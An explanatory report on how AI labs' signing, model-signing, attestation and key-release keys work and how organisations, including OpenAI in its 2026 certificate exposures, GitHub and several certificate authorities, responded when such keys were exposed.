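# Incident response when an AI lab's signing or attestation keys are compromised

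## Which keys does an AI lab rely on?

A cryptographic key is a secret number that lets only its holder do something, such as sign or decrypt a file. A key is compromised when its holder loses that exclusive control. AI companies use keys to sign the apps that people install and the model files that people download. OpenAI had to deal with two exposures of signing certificates in 2026. Companies may also encrypt a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, so that only approved machines can read them. They also depend on keys they do not own, above all the ones inside the processors that run their models. Incident response after a compromise means finding out what the lost key could do, getting everybody to stop accepting it, and replacing it.

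### How a signature works

Digital signatures use a pair of keys generated together. The owner keeps the signing key secret and publishes the public key. Only the signing key can make a signature, which anyone with the public key can then check. To sign a file, the signer uses a program to compute the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes, and then signs the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash under the hash functions in current use, so signing the hash is as good as signing the whole file.

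NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes how the company signs the AI models it distributes through its online catalog, NGC. Just before publication, a signing program computes a hash for each file of the model and writes the hashes into a list, the manifest. The program signs the manifest with NVIDIA's signing key, and NVIDIA publishes the signature as a separate file next to the model. A user downloads the model, the signature and a certificate that contains NVIDIA's public key. The user's software then acts as the verifier, the program or person that checks a signature and decides whether to trust what it covers. It checks the signature on the manifest with the public key, recomputes the hash of every downloaded file and compares the results with the manifest. If even one byte has changed since NVIDIA signed, a hash will differ and the check will fail.

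A passing signature check proves that someone with access to NVIDIA's signing key signed exactly these files. A thief who has the key can produce signatures that also pass, and nobody could tell them from NVIDIA's own by examining the files.

The user also needs a reason to believe that the public key is NVIDIA's. A certificate provides this through a statement, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that a given public key belongs to a named person, company or device. Authorities keep their most valuable key, the root key, out of daily use. The root key signs certificates for a few intermediate keys, which sign the end certificates that publishers use. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes such a chain for the files that list the measurements NVIDIA devices should report. A root authority certifies a sub-authority for each product, the sub-authority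 certifies a product signer, and the product signer signs the file. A verifier needs to know only the root beforehand. Starting from the file, it checks each signature with the public key in the next certificate up, and it accepts the file if the chain ends at a root it already trusts.

If a thief takes the product signer's key, NVIDIA can certify a new one without replacing the root. The theft of a root key is far worse, because every verifier that trusts the root must remove it from its list of trusted roots. Verifiers also need to get that list from a safe source. NVIDIA's instructions tell model users to download the certificate from the same catalog service that delivers the model, so an attacker who controls that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. Operating systems and browsers avoid this problem by shipping with their roots built in.

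Certificates expire on a fixed date. If a key leaks before then, the remedy is revocation, which means declaring the certificate or key untrusted and getting verifiers to act on that. Rotation means replacing the key with a new one and moving signers and verifiers to it. Files the owner signed before the theft are still genuine, so responders may set a trust cutoff, a date after which verifiers reject any new signatures made with the old key. The blast radius of a compromise is everything a holder of the key can make verifiers accept, plus everything already signed that becomes doubtful. To make theft harder, companies keep important keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that signs on request and does not let anyone copy the key out.

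### Five jobs for keys

| Key | Who holds it | Who checks | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| App signing | The lab, under a certificate from a CA or from the platform's owner | The user's operating system | The named publisher's key signed this exact app |
| Model signing | The lab or another publisher | Users, model hubs, serving systems that someone has set up to check | The files match the manifest that the publisher's key signed |
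| Deployment authorization | The lab | The lab's own build and serving systems | Someone with the approval key cleared this build or model to run |
| Hardware attestation | The chip itself; its maker certifies the key | Whoever relies on the machine, including key services | A genuine chip of a stated type reported this software |
| Key release | A key management service | The service, which checks the attestation before it acts | The machine met the release policy. This key decrypts and signs nothing |

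Code signing is the oldest use of keys in the table. It lets a computer check who published a piece of software and whether anyone has altered it. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, trace it to the makers of operating systems; Microsoft announced its scheme, Authenticode, in June 1996. On a Mac, Apple issues the developer's certificate and also requires notarization, in which it checks and approves the signed app. A lab's Mac app therefore needs both the lab's signature and Apple's approval to open normally, so after a leak the lab needs a new key and Apple's cooperation.

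Kalu and Davis also argue that signing is still needed even though download sites such as PyPI and Hugging Face now control who may publish. Software often reaches users through mirrors, company caches or removable drives, where the site's controls no longer apply, and a checksum from a trusted site confirms the content without identifying who made it. A signature travels with the file, but this also helps an attacker who has a lab's leaked key, because a malicious file with a valid signature passes the check on every mirror too.

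### Model signing since 2025

Model signing applies the method to a whole model by having the publisher sign a manifest of its files. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer built a library for it within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. When Google announced the first stable version, it justified signing on the grounds that a model is an "uninspectable collection of weights", which an attacker can alter without a reader noticing. The group settled the format in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a detached signature file that lists every file in the release with its hash, allows optional annotations and ends with one signature covering all of these contents. The manifest can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers (which cut text into the units a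 model reads) and datasets.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that includes staff of Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, argues for signing one manifest of file hashes in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). If each file had its own signature, the parts of a model could get out of sync, and users would have to fetch and check every signature. A list of hashes also lets a computer process many files in parallel, and a user who needs only one version of the weights can check that version alone. The coalition recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with the model in between. It also advises users to check the model right after download and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory.

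The format lets a publisher sign using a company's own certificate authority, a self-signed certificate, a bare key pair or a service called Sigstore. Google recommends Sigstore as the default because, it says, the average developer would not want to manage keys and rotate them after a compromise. With Sigstore there is no long-lived signing key to steal. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the training system proves its identity with a login token and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public, append-only record designed to make removals detectable. Proof of that entry lets users check the model long after the certificate has expired. The lab must guard the login and trust the service's certificate authority.

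Publishers have adopted the format faster than users have. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025. HiddenLayer lists Google's model hub Kaggle as an adopter, and IBM signs its Granite models under a named identity, though IBM's *Signature verification* still labels the feature experimental. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) concludes that checking signatures when a server downloads a model "remains manual". For example, NVIDIA's serving software compares checksums automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure that the customer carries out. The coalition's statement that signing "completely" eliminates the risk from a malicious distributor therefore holds only for users who check the signatures.

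A signature does not show that a model performs well or is safe, as the coalition points out. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, adds that signing files at rest does not cover the training data or the model's answers. Signing only the weights also leaves out the prompt templates, scripts and configuration files that deployed models use. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed what users saw from fifteen deployed models by altering those files and leaving the weights alone. A signed manifest covering the whole bundle would expose changes made after signing, but it would not help if the publisher signed malicious files. It also protects less if the verifier tolerates extra files. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, which extends the same format to add-on instructions for AI agents, includes an option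 to ignore unsigned files and advises strict checking for production releases.

Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the signed weights. Usually a third party has made this copy by storing the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of quantized files in one popular format and could assess 198. None disclosed enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get the same bytes. This is largely a failure of record-keeping, since the format has no field for the software environment used in the conversion. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. The third party could sign the quantized file, but the signature would only identify who made it, not show that it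 came faithfully from the lab's weights. After a key incident, a lab can list the official files it signed but has no comparable way to vouch for the copies that people use.

### Approval to deploy

A deployment authorization is a signed approval that a lab's systems require before they run a build or model. Someone who stole the approval key could make those systems accept an unapproved build or model, but would still have to get it onto the systems.

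AI labs have published little about which keys they rely on. The closest source is Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections. Employees who need access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. Their access expires automatically. Anthropic also requires cryptographically signed changes in its most sensitive code repositories, and its build pipeline verifies signatures. Partners that host its models must have "access approval controls for model deployments". The report's security section does not describe a key that signs the approval to run a model, or the machines that would check such a signature.

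OpenAI's account of security for its partnerships with governments mentions "hardware-backed security" and "strong cryptographic safeguards" but does not discuss keys. An earlier article, Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, reported in 2024 that several people had to approve changes to infrastructure and grants of access to unreleased weights. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether an approval rests on a signature or on permissions in an access system. The difference would be large in an incident. Administrators can block a hijacked account in one place, but if an approval key is compromised, they have to find every system that accepts the matching public key.

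### Attestation and key release

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them to compute with them. Without further protection, a lab that runs its model in another company's data center has to trust everyone who controls the machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a workload and encrypts its memory, and it is designed to keep out even the machine's operator. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design study by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes how to run a model this way when the model's owner, the user who sends data and the company that supplies the computers do not trust one another.

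The arrangement depends on attestation. As the machine starts, the hardware takes measurements, which are hashes of the software it loads, beginning with the boot process. It then issues a report identifying the device and what it is running. It signs the report with an attestation key, usually unique to one chip, or with another key certified by the attestation key. A remote verifier follows the certificates up to the chip maker's root and compares the measurements with a list of approved software. The report proves that a genuine chip measured that software, but not that the software is free of flaws.

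The lab does not make or hold the attestation key, which sits in the chip. The chip's maker, such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, signs the certificate that lets others trust the key, so a lab cannot rotate it the way it rotates its app's key. The lab can refuse reports from a chip or a whole product line, but it then loses their computing power. Otherwise it must wait for the maker's TCB (trusted computing base) recovery, in which the maker patches the flaw, recertifies patched machines and marks the old version untrusted. Researchers have already extracted such keys and forged attestations with them. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a system that combines attestation from Intel processors and NVIDIA accelerators, so that users need not rely on a single provider's root of trust. Whether two reports are harder to forge than one depends on how firmly the system ties both to the same machine.

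Attestation matters most to a lab when it controls the release of the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design works in four steps:

1. A key management service outside the TEE holds the key that decrypts the weights, or a second key that unlocks it.
2. The program inside the TEE opens an encrypted connection to the service. Its messages pass through the untrusted host, which cannot read them.
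3. The program sends an attestation report that includes a public key it has just generated.
4. The service checks the report, encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back. Only the program in the TEE has the matching secret half.

NVIDIA has published a similar reference architecture, in which the model provider ships an encrypted virtual machine and encrypted weights to whoever operates the hardware. The operator can start the service but cannot read the model. A separate authority applies the model provider's policy to decide whether to release the weights' key. NVIDIA lists threats the design will not stop, including physical attacks, flaws in the software inside the virtual machine, and a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. Key release also links the two kinds of key, because a forger whose attestation passes receives the weights'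 key from a correctly working service, even if none of the lab's own keys have leaked.

Who else can get at the weights depends on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the cloud provider's service the most convenient option, but anyone who takes over the lab's administrator account there could change the access policy. Running the service on the lab's own machines removes that risk, but the lab must then write the attestation check itself and get it right. Running it inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps the key from leaving protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret a weight security report from the research institute RAND as effectively requiring this third option for models that need protection from the most capable states. It is hard to build because some current TEEs have no persistent storage for a key.

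### Four ways to lose control of a key

Someone who copies a key from a file, build log or backup can sign with it on any computer, and the lab will have no record of what they sign. Hardware security modules (HSMs) are designed to prevent this, as is threshold signing, which splits a key among several holders so that none has all of it.

In misuse in place, an intruder uses a key without taking it, for example by sending commands to an HSM to get valid signatures. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that anyone who can edit a key service's access policy can, in effect, decrypt the weights. The Coalition for Secure AI cites the 2020 SolarWinds attack as a case of leaked signing keys, but it fits better here because the attackers inserted code into the company's build system and the company's normal process signed the result. Replacing the key would not have kept them out. Because the signatures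 come from the owner's own equipment, the owner can use its logs to identify which ones to distrust.

An attacker can work out a weak key without stealing it. Keys are usually weak because the computer that generated them used poor randomness. In 2008 the Debian project, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, disclosed that a faulty change to its cryptographic software had for almost two years produced keys from a set small enough to list in full. Replacing a weak key with another from the same generator does not help, and every other key from that generator is suspect.

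A certificate authority can also, through error or intrusion, certify an attacker's public key under the lab's name, even though the lab's own key stays secret. Rotating the lab's key does not help, because verifiers accept the attacker's certificate until the authority revokes it or they stop trusting the authority. Sigstore's short-lived certificates have a similar weakness, since an attacker who takes over the login that a lab uses for releases can get a valid certificate in the lab's name. The transparency log will record the certificate, so the lab will learn of it if someone there monitors the log.

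## What happened when OpenAI's signing certificates were exposed?

OpenAI appears to be the only large AI developer that has publicly reported an exposure of its app-signing keys. It reported one on April 10, 2026, and another on May 13. Both times, attackers put malware into free software libraries that many companies use, and OpenAI's computers downloaded it. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused its keys, but it replaced them each time and gave Mac users about a month before the old certificate stopped working.

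### A poisoned library in the signing workflow

Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to fetch data over the web. On March 31, 2026, hackers who had hijacked a developer's account published two infected versions of it on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Quartz (2026), citing Forbes, reported that the attackers had tricked their way onto the lead maintainer's computer and stolen the npm login. The infected versions stayed up for about three hours. The news outlet Axios, which is unrelated to the library, reported in *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) that Google had linked the wider campaign to a North Korean group.

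One of OpenAI's automated jobs downloaded and ran an infected version that day. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the job was part of the process for signing Mac apps. It ran on GitHub Actions, a service that performs a project's routine tasks, such as building and testing, as "workflows". The workflow had access to the signing certificate and notarization material for the ChatGPT desktop app, the Atlas browser, the Codex coding app and the command-line version of Codex. Like most companies, OpenAI uses "certificate" to mean the certificate together with its signing key, which a thief would need because the certificate itself is public.

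OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the key, based on when the malware ran, when the workflow loaded the certificate, and the order of the steps. If the malware had finished before the key arrived, for example, it would have found nothing to copy. OpenAI did not publish the timings, so outsiders cannot check this. OpenAI still treated the key as compromised. That was sensible, because an unnecessary rotation makes users install an update, while leaving a stolen key in use could let a thief pass off malware as ChatGPT.

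### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI hired an outside digital forensics and incident response firm. OpenAI also rotated the certificate, published new builds of all the affected Mac apps and checked that nobody had altered the software it had already released. It then used Apple's notarization system to look for past misuse of the certificate and prevent future misuse.

Apple notarizes each Mac app individually, so OpenAI could check everything notarized under its name for apps it did not recognize. It found none. This is good evidence that nobody had gotten a fake OpenAI app through Apple's checks, but weaker evidence that nobody had used the key, because a thief can sign a file without sending anything to Apple.

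OpenAI also arranged for Apple to stop notarizing software signed with the old certificate. A thief could still sign a fake app with it, but macOS would block the app by default because it was not notarized. Users could override the warning and open the app anyway.

The full revocation came later, on May 8. Revoking a Mac certificate affects every app signed with it, including genuine copies already on people's computers, and OpenAI expected macOS to block new downloads and first launches of those apps. With new notarizations stopped, it judged that it could wait and let people update through the apps themselves. Revoking sooner carried a risk because an app that macOS will not open cannot update itself. Its owner would have to look for an installer, and a stolen signing key can make a fake installer look genuine. OpenAI warned users not to install its apps from emails, messages, advertisements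 or third-party sites, and promised to revoke the certificate earlier if it saw malicious activity. The company described the delay as a 30-day window, though May 8 was 28 days after the announcement.

OpenAI named two mistakes in the workflow's configuration as the root cause. The workflow referred to a reusable component by a floating tag, which its maintainers can move to different code at any time, instead of by the hash of an exact version. It also didn't set `minimumReleaseAge`, which makes the package manager (the program that downloads libraries) refuse versions published too recently. The infected Axios versions were online for only about three hours, so a one-day minimum would have kept them out.

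### Malware warnings on genuine apps

After the revocation took effect, some Mac users saw a pop-up stating that macOS had not opened ChatGPT because it contained malware, and the system then moved the app to the trash, according to Heise's *Alleged malware*. Users also reported this for Codex and Atlas, and Heise's editors saw it happen with Atlas on their own equipment. Sometimes the warning appeared when no one had opened the app, for instance just after a restart. Only outdated versions triggered it. AppleInsider attributed the warnings to XProtect, the malware protection built into macOS, and told readers to reinstall the app from OpenAI's site.

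The apps did not contain malware. A genuine old copy of Atlas and a forgery made with the stolen key would carry equally valid signatures, so revoking the certificate made macOS reject both. OpenAI had announced the deadline and shown notices in its apps, but Heise observed that not everyone was likely to have seen them. OpenAI had also written only that old versions "may not be functional", without mentioning that macOS would label them as malware or delete them.

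Following the instructions did not work for at least one person. In a May 10 post on Apple's support forum, *macos deleted my chatgpt Atlas*, Matiello11 (2026) described losing a copy of Atlas that had worked for months. The user downloaded the installer again from OpenAI's website, and macOS deleted that too, with the same message. Nobody in the thread worked out why, but the download may still have been an old installer. Two people who replied pointed to the "Open Anyway" option in the Mac's settings, but cautioned that it was only for files that certainly came from OpenAI. False alarms about real apps give people a reason to use that option, and OpenAI's protection against fake apps depended on people not using it.

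Some companies let their staff run only approved software and identify OpenAI's apps by the fingerprint (hash) of OpenAI's certificate. The fingerprint changed with the rotation, so OpenAI asked these companies on a help page to update their lists. Companies that used OpenAI's Team ID, the identifier for its developer account, could leave their lists alone because the ID stayed the same. However, a rule based only on the Team ID does not distinguish the old certificate from the new one, so it would not by itself stop an app signed with the exposed key.

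### The second exposure, through employees' computers

On May 11, three days after that revocation, attackers compromised TanStack, a popular collection of free tools for building user interfaces. They published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They slipped code into the project's automated release process, which published the packages using its own legitimate permissions. The attackers therefore misused TanStack's publishing access without stealing its npm credentials. The malware collected passwords and access tokens from the computers that installed it, and tried to spread by republishing whatever packages each victim maintained. Outside researchers spotted the attack in about 20 minutes.

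The malware had reached two OpenAI employees' devices by then or soon after. OpenAI disclosed this on May 13 in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Intruders had accessed some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could open and had taken what OpenAI called "limited credential material". Those repositories contained signing certificates. The announcement's main text lists certificates for iOS, macOS and Windows, and its questions and answers add Android.

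The May exposure looks worse than the first. In April, OpenAI had one workflow to examine and reasons to think that the key had not left it. In May, it confirmed that credentials had left repositories that also held signing keys, but did not say whether the keys had left too or whether they were encrypted. OpenAI also had to replace the certificate it had introduced in April. This is clear from the version numbers in its two announcements, which list the first app versions signed with the April certificate and the last versions signed with the one being replaced. Mac users who had updated by May 8 had to update again by June 12.

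OpenAI had more to contain this time because the intruders had used employees' access. It isolated the affected devices and accounts, ended login sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the workflows that deploy code. It again hired a forensics firm, reviewed past notarizations, arranged a block on new ones and re-signed its apps with new certificates. It set full revocation of the Mac certificate for June 12, 30 days after the announcement. It gave the same reasons for waiting and again promised to act sooner if it found misuse.

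These measures protect Macs best. OpenAI wrote that it had reviewed notarizations to confirm that "no unexpected software signing" had occurred, but notarization records cover only software submitted to Apple, so this review could not detect a Windows program signed with the Windows key. Windows also has no equivalent of mandatory notarization that could block a fake app while OpenAI waited to revoke. OpenAI told users of its Windows and iOS apps that they did not need to do anything, and it gave no revocation date for its Windows, iOS or Android keys.

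After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun introducing controls against this kind of attack. It had tightened credential protection in its build and release pipeline, started to apply the `minimumReleaseAge` waiting period, and added software that checks where new packages come from. It was rolling out these controls in phases, and the two employees' devices did not yet have the new configuration, which OpenAI said would have prevented the download. The waiting period was therefore missing from a workflow in March and from two computers in May, 41 days later.

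Another gap was that the first repair concentrated on the pipeline, while signing keys were also stored in repositories that employees could open from their work computers. Malware on one of those computers could therefore reach the keys without going through the pipeline. If OpenAI had kept the keys in a hardware security module, the intruders could not have copied them out of a repository, although they might still have found a way to request signatures. Checking the origin of packages might not have helped much either, because the malicious versions did come from TanStack's release process.

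### GitHub's theft three years earlier

GitHub had earlier lost control of signing keys in a similar way. On December 6, 2022, someone used a stolen access token to copy repositories for two of its apps, GitHub Desktop and the text editor Atom. The repositories held certificates for signing automated releases (GitHub, 2023). Three were still valid, two for Windows and one for the Mac. GitHub noticed the next day and cancelled the token.

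The copied certificates were password-protected, and GitHub saw no evidence that the thief had decrypted them. GitHub disclosed the theft on January 30, 2023, and revoked all three certificates on February 2.

| Incident | Exposure | Disclosure | Revocation of the Mac certificate | Exposure to disclosure | Disclosure to revocation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | December 6, 2022 | January 30, 2023 | February 2, 2023 | 55 days | 3 days | 58 days |
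| OpenAI, Axios library | March 31, 2026 | April 10 | May 8 | 10 days | 28 days | 38 days |
| OpenAI, TanStack | May 11, 2026 | May 13 | June 12 (date announced) | 2 days | 30 days | 32 days |

The table's count for the TanStack case starts from the day attackers published the packages, because OpenAI did not say when its employees' devices installed them.

GitHub's users had about as much time to update as OpenAI's, even though GitHub gave three days' notice and OpenAI gave four weeks. GitHub had released a version of Desktop signed with new certificates on January 4, 29 days before the revocation, so anyone who updated in the ordinary way during January was already safe. The main difference is that GitHub's users did not know about the theft for nearly eight weeks and had no particular reason to suspect an app with a valid GitHub signature. In the meantime, GitHub relied on the password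 and, at least by the time of the announcement, on Apple, which was helping it watch for new programs signed with the exposed Mac certificate. GitHub did not mention a block on notarization.

GitHub could not wait for the Mac certificate to expire because it was valid until 2027. Revoking it disabled ten versions of Desktop for Mac, while Desktop for Windows kept working. Atom users were worse off because GitHub had already retired the editor and did not issue a newly signed release, so they had to go back to an older version.

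### Other AI developers

The TanStack attack also hit Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral (2026) traced its case to one developer's device and reported no impact on its infrastructure. Attackers published tampered versions of the software kits that customers use to connect to Mistral's models. These stayed on npm and on PyPI, the Python package registry, for roughly three hours each. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reported that Mistral also confirmed the criminals had compromised one of its code management systems, though it maintained that they had not reached its core repositories. The attackers offered the stolen data for sale. Mistral is not known to have lost a signing key. The attackers did not need one to publish malware under its name because they had access to its publishing accounts.

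In October 2026 an exposed key led to a malicious release of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many AI developers use. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported that in May the company behind it had accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. Months later an attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code repositories and release a version that stole users' credentials. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads in the roughly two hours before the package was removed. The exposed key was an access key, but a company could make the same mistake with a signing key. OpenAI avoided it by replacing its key even though it thought nobody had taken it.

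As of early December 2026, no AI developer is publicly known to have leaked a key for signing models or for authorizing deployments. That is only weak evidence that such keys are safe. Few developers sign their models, and those who use Sigstore have no long-lived signing key to lose. Outsiders do not know which labs use a signing key to authorize deployments. A lab that lost a deployment key could also keep the incident quiet more easily than OpenAI could, because it could replace the key on its own servers without customers noticing. OpenAI had to tell millions of people to update when it replaced its Mac certificate.

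## What happened when certificate authorities lost control of their keys?

A certificate authority (CA) that loses control of a key puts more people at risk than a company that loses its signing key. The CA's key can certify an attacker's public key under any name, so every company's users are exposed, not just one company's. Software makers therefore decide for themselves which authorities to trust. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each run a root program, a team that maintains the list of trusted roots shipped with the company's products and can remove an authority from it.

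### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority (CA) that issued certificates for websites, including many of the Dutch government's. Intruders got into its public web servers in June 2011 and then reached the servers that issued certificates. DigiNotar kept its CA keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), but the intruders controlled servers that could request signatures from those devices. On July 10 they issued themselves a certificate valid for every Google site. Fox-IT, the Dutch security company that investigated the breach, counted 531 fraudulent certificates.

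DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on July 19. It revoked the fraudulent certificates it could find, hired a security firm and decided it had dealt with the problem. It did not tell the public or the browser makers. It had also missed the fraudulent Google certificate, which someone used from early August to intercept connections to Google in Iran. Fox-IT could estimate the scale because browsers often send a request to an authority to check whether a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar had received these requests for the Google certificate from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran.

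An Iranian Gmail user exposed the attack. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites could use, so it showed a warning, and the user asked about it on a Google help forum in late August. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on August 29, 41 days after it discovered the intrusion.

By then revoking individual certificates was not enough, because DigiNotar's logs sat on servers that the intruders had controlled and nobody could be sure that the list of 531 was complete. The browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates altogether. The Dutch government at first asked for an exception for its own certificates, but withdrew the request on September 3 after seeing Fox-IT's early findings, and took over the company's operations. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for a week so that government sites would not all fail at once. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt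 on September 20, 22 days after the attack became public. Mozilla told the other authorities to audit their own security, according to eWeek's *Mozilla Demands All CAs Audit Security in Light of DigiNotar SSL Breach*.

### DigiCert, 2026

An attacker compromised DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, by sending a malicious file through its customer support chat. *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise* (NewMaxx, 2026) summarizes the final incident report that DigiCert filed with Mozilla. The compromise led DigiCert to wrongly issue 27 "extended validation" code-signing certificates, which authorities are supposed to issue only after checking that the company named in the certificate legally exists. The attacker used the certificates to sign malware from the Zhong Stealer family.

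DigiCert's own monitoring did not catch the wrongly issued certificates. An outside researcher told the company, which then revoked 60 certificates, more than twice the number it had wrongly issued.

DigiCert's systems signed the 27 certificates with a genuine CA key that no one had stolen. Replacing that key would therefore have disrupted every honest customer whose certificates relied on it without fixing the vulnerability. DigiCert could revoke certificates one by one because, unlike DigiNotar, it could identify which ones to distrust.

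### eMudhra's damaged keys

eMudhra is an Indian authority that sells certificates under the brand emSign. In October 2026 an outsider showed that anyone could work out the secret keys of eight of its intermediate authorities.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 30, 2025 | eMudhra creates the keys |
| June 3–6, 2025 | Another authority reports faulty signatures, and eMudhra treats the symptom |
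| October 17, 2026, 18:05 UTC | Chrome's root program receives the researcher's report |
| 19:45 UTC | Chrome's block is in place |
| 20:06 UTC | Mozilla receives the report |
| 22:59 UTC | Mozilla finishes sending the block to Firefox |
| October 18 | eMudhra revokes the eight certificates |
| October 19 | Apple blocks them; eMudhra states that its other new authorities are unaffected |
| October 20 | Microsoft blocks them; Google and Mozilla publish; Go, a programming language, ships an emergency release |
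| October 22 | eMudhra announces that it will stop selling website certificates |
| Early November | eMudhra revokes the eight authorities it had called unaffected |

A script caused the key compromise at eMudhra. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) describes the report the company published in November. At a key ceremony, the formal procedure in which an authority creates its keys, eMudhra's staff generated 16 keys in one manufacturer's HSMs, intending to move them to another manufacturer's HSMs at sites in the United States and Europe. Moving keys between brands is difficult, so they wrote a Python script to do it. They tested it that day, and for the test the company approved switching off a mode that holds the source HSM to a US government security standard.

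After the trial transfer, the script read each key out of the HSM into the ordinary memory of the ceremony computer and rebuilt the key from that copy. For eight keys, a faulty line in the script kept only a small fragment of the secret number. The damaged copies had labels almost identical to the originals', and eMudhra sent the damaged copies for certification.

Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) attributed the weakness to poor randomness during key generation. According to eMudhra's later report, the HSMs had worked correctly, but the script had spoiled the copies. An HSM cannot protect a key after a procedure has exported it.

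A damaged key still makes valid signatures, so nothing stopped working. The certificates passed automated format checks and two rounds of independent audits. Nobody at the ceremony tested the keys' strength or compared the key in each certificate with the one the HSM had first generated, though either check would have exposed the fault.

eMudhra also missed a warning a few weeks after the ceremony. Authorities sign the lists of certificates they have revoked, and on June 3, 2025, the British authority Sectigo emailed eMudhra that the signatures on the lists of six intermediates did not check out. The email landed in quarantine, according to eMudhra's incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla (2025), the public tracker where authorities must explain their failures. Sectigo then raised the matter there itself. In a companion report on Mozilla Bugzilla, eMudhra attributed the bad signatures to an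 incorrect key configuration. It re-signed the lists with the keys that matched the certificates, which were the weak ones. The signatures then checked out. eMudhra had found two different keys for the same authority, and it did not find out why. The weak keys stayed in place for another 16 months.

### From report to block

The researcher, whom Mozilla credited only as Wayne, signed a short message with each of the eight secret keys and sent the signatures to the root programs. This proved that Wayne had the keys without revealing them. Chrome's team checked the finding and had a block in place 1 hour and 40 minutes after the report arrived. Mozilla took 2 hours and 53 minutes. Both browsers fetch a list of blocked certificates automatically, so users did not need to update or restart anything.

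The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026) explained that Sectigo had separately certified the same eight public keys under one of its own roots. An attacker could therefore have built a certificate chain to a trusted root without using eMudhra's. Chrome's block covered both chains because it matched the public keys, whichever certificate they appeared in.

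Some evidence suggests that nobody attacked browser users before the block. Chrome and some other browsers accept a website certificate only if it appears in public transparency logs, and the Chrome Root Program found no logged website certificate under the compromised intermediates from before its block. That finding does not cover software that ignores the logs, or the two of the eight intermediates that existed to certify code-signing keys. Anyone who had worked out either of those two keys could have certified a fake software publisher, such as an AI lab. India's computer emergency team reported no malicious use as of October 21, but Otto (2026), in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*, noted that nobody knows whether anyone used the keys.

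After the weakness in eight eMudhra keys was disclosed, people tried to use them. The security researcher Scott Helme had recovered all eight on a laptop in under a second, so anyone with modest skill could do the same. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, reported evidence of attempted exploitation on October 30. AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026) gives the total for one week. The total counts attempted connections, some of which probably came from people testing whether their own software was still exposed.

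### Software outside the browsers

Many programs check website certificates without a browser. Programs written in Go, a language common in server software, include their own verifier, which does not check for revocation or read the browsers' block lists. The Go team therefore had to write the block into Go itself, as The Hacker News' *Go Issues Emergency Update Blocking Eight CA Keys Over Undisclosed Security Concerns* (2026) described. Because a Go program contains the verifier from the version of Go used to build it, developers had to rebuild each program with the new release, and everyone running the program had to install the new version.

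Dennis Jackson, a cryptography engineer at Mozilla, kept a public list of such software in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). It listed fixed versions of Python's certificate bundle, several Rust libraries, Ubuntu and Electron (a toolkit for desktop apps), while fixes for Node.js and Composer were still pending. macOS had blocked the intermediates, but curl, the command-line download tool that comes with it, relied on a separate file that still listed them as trusted.

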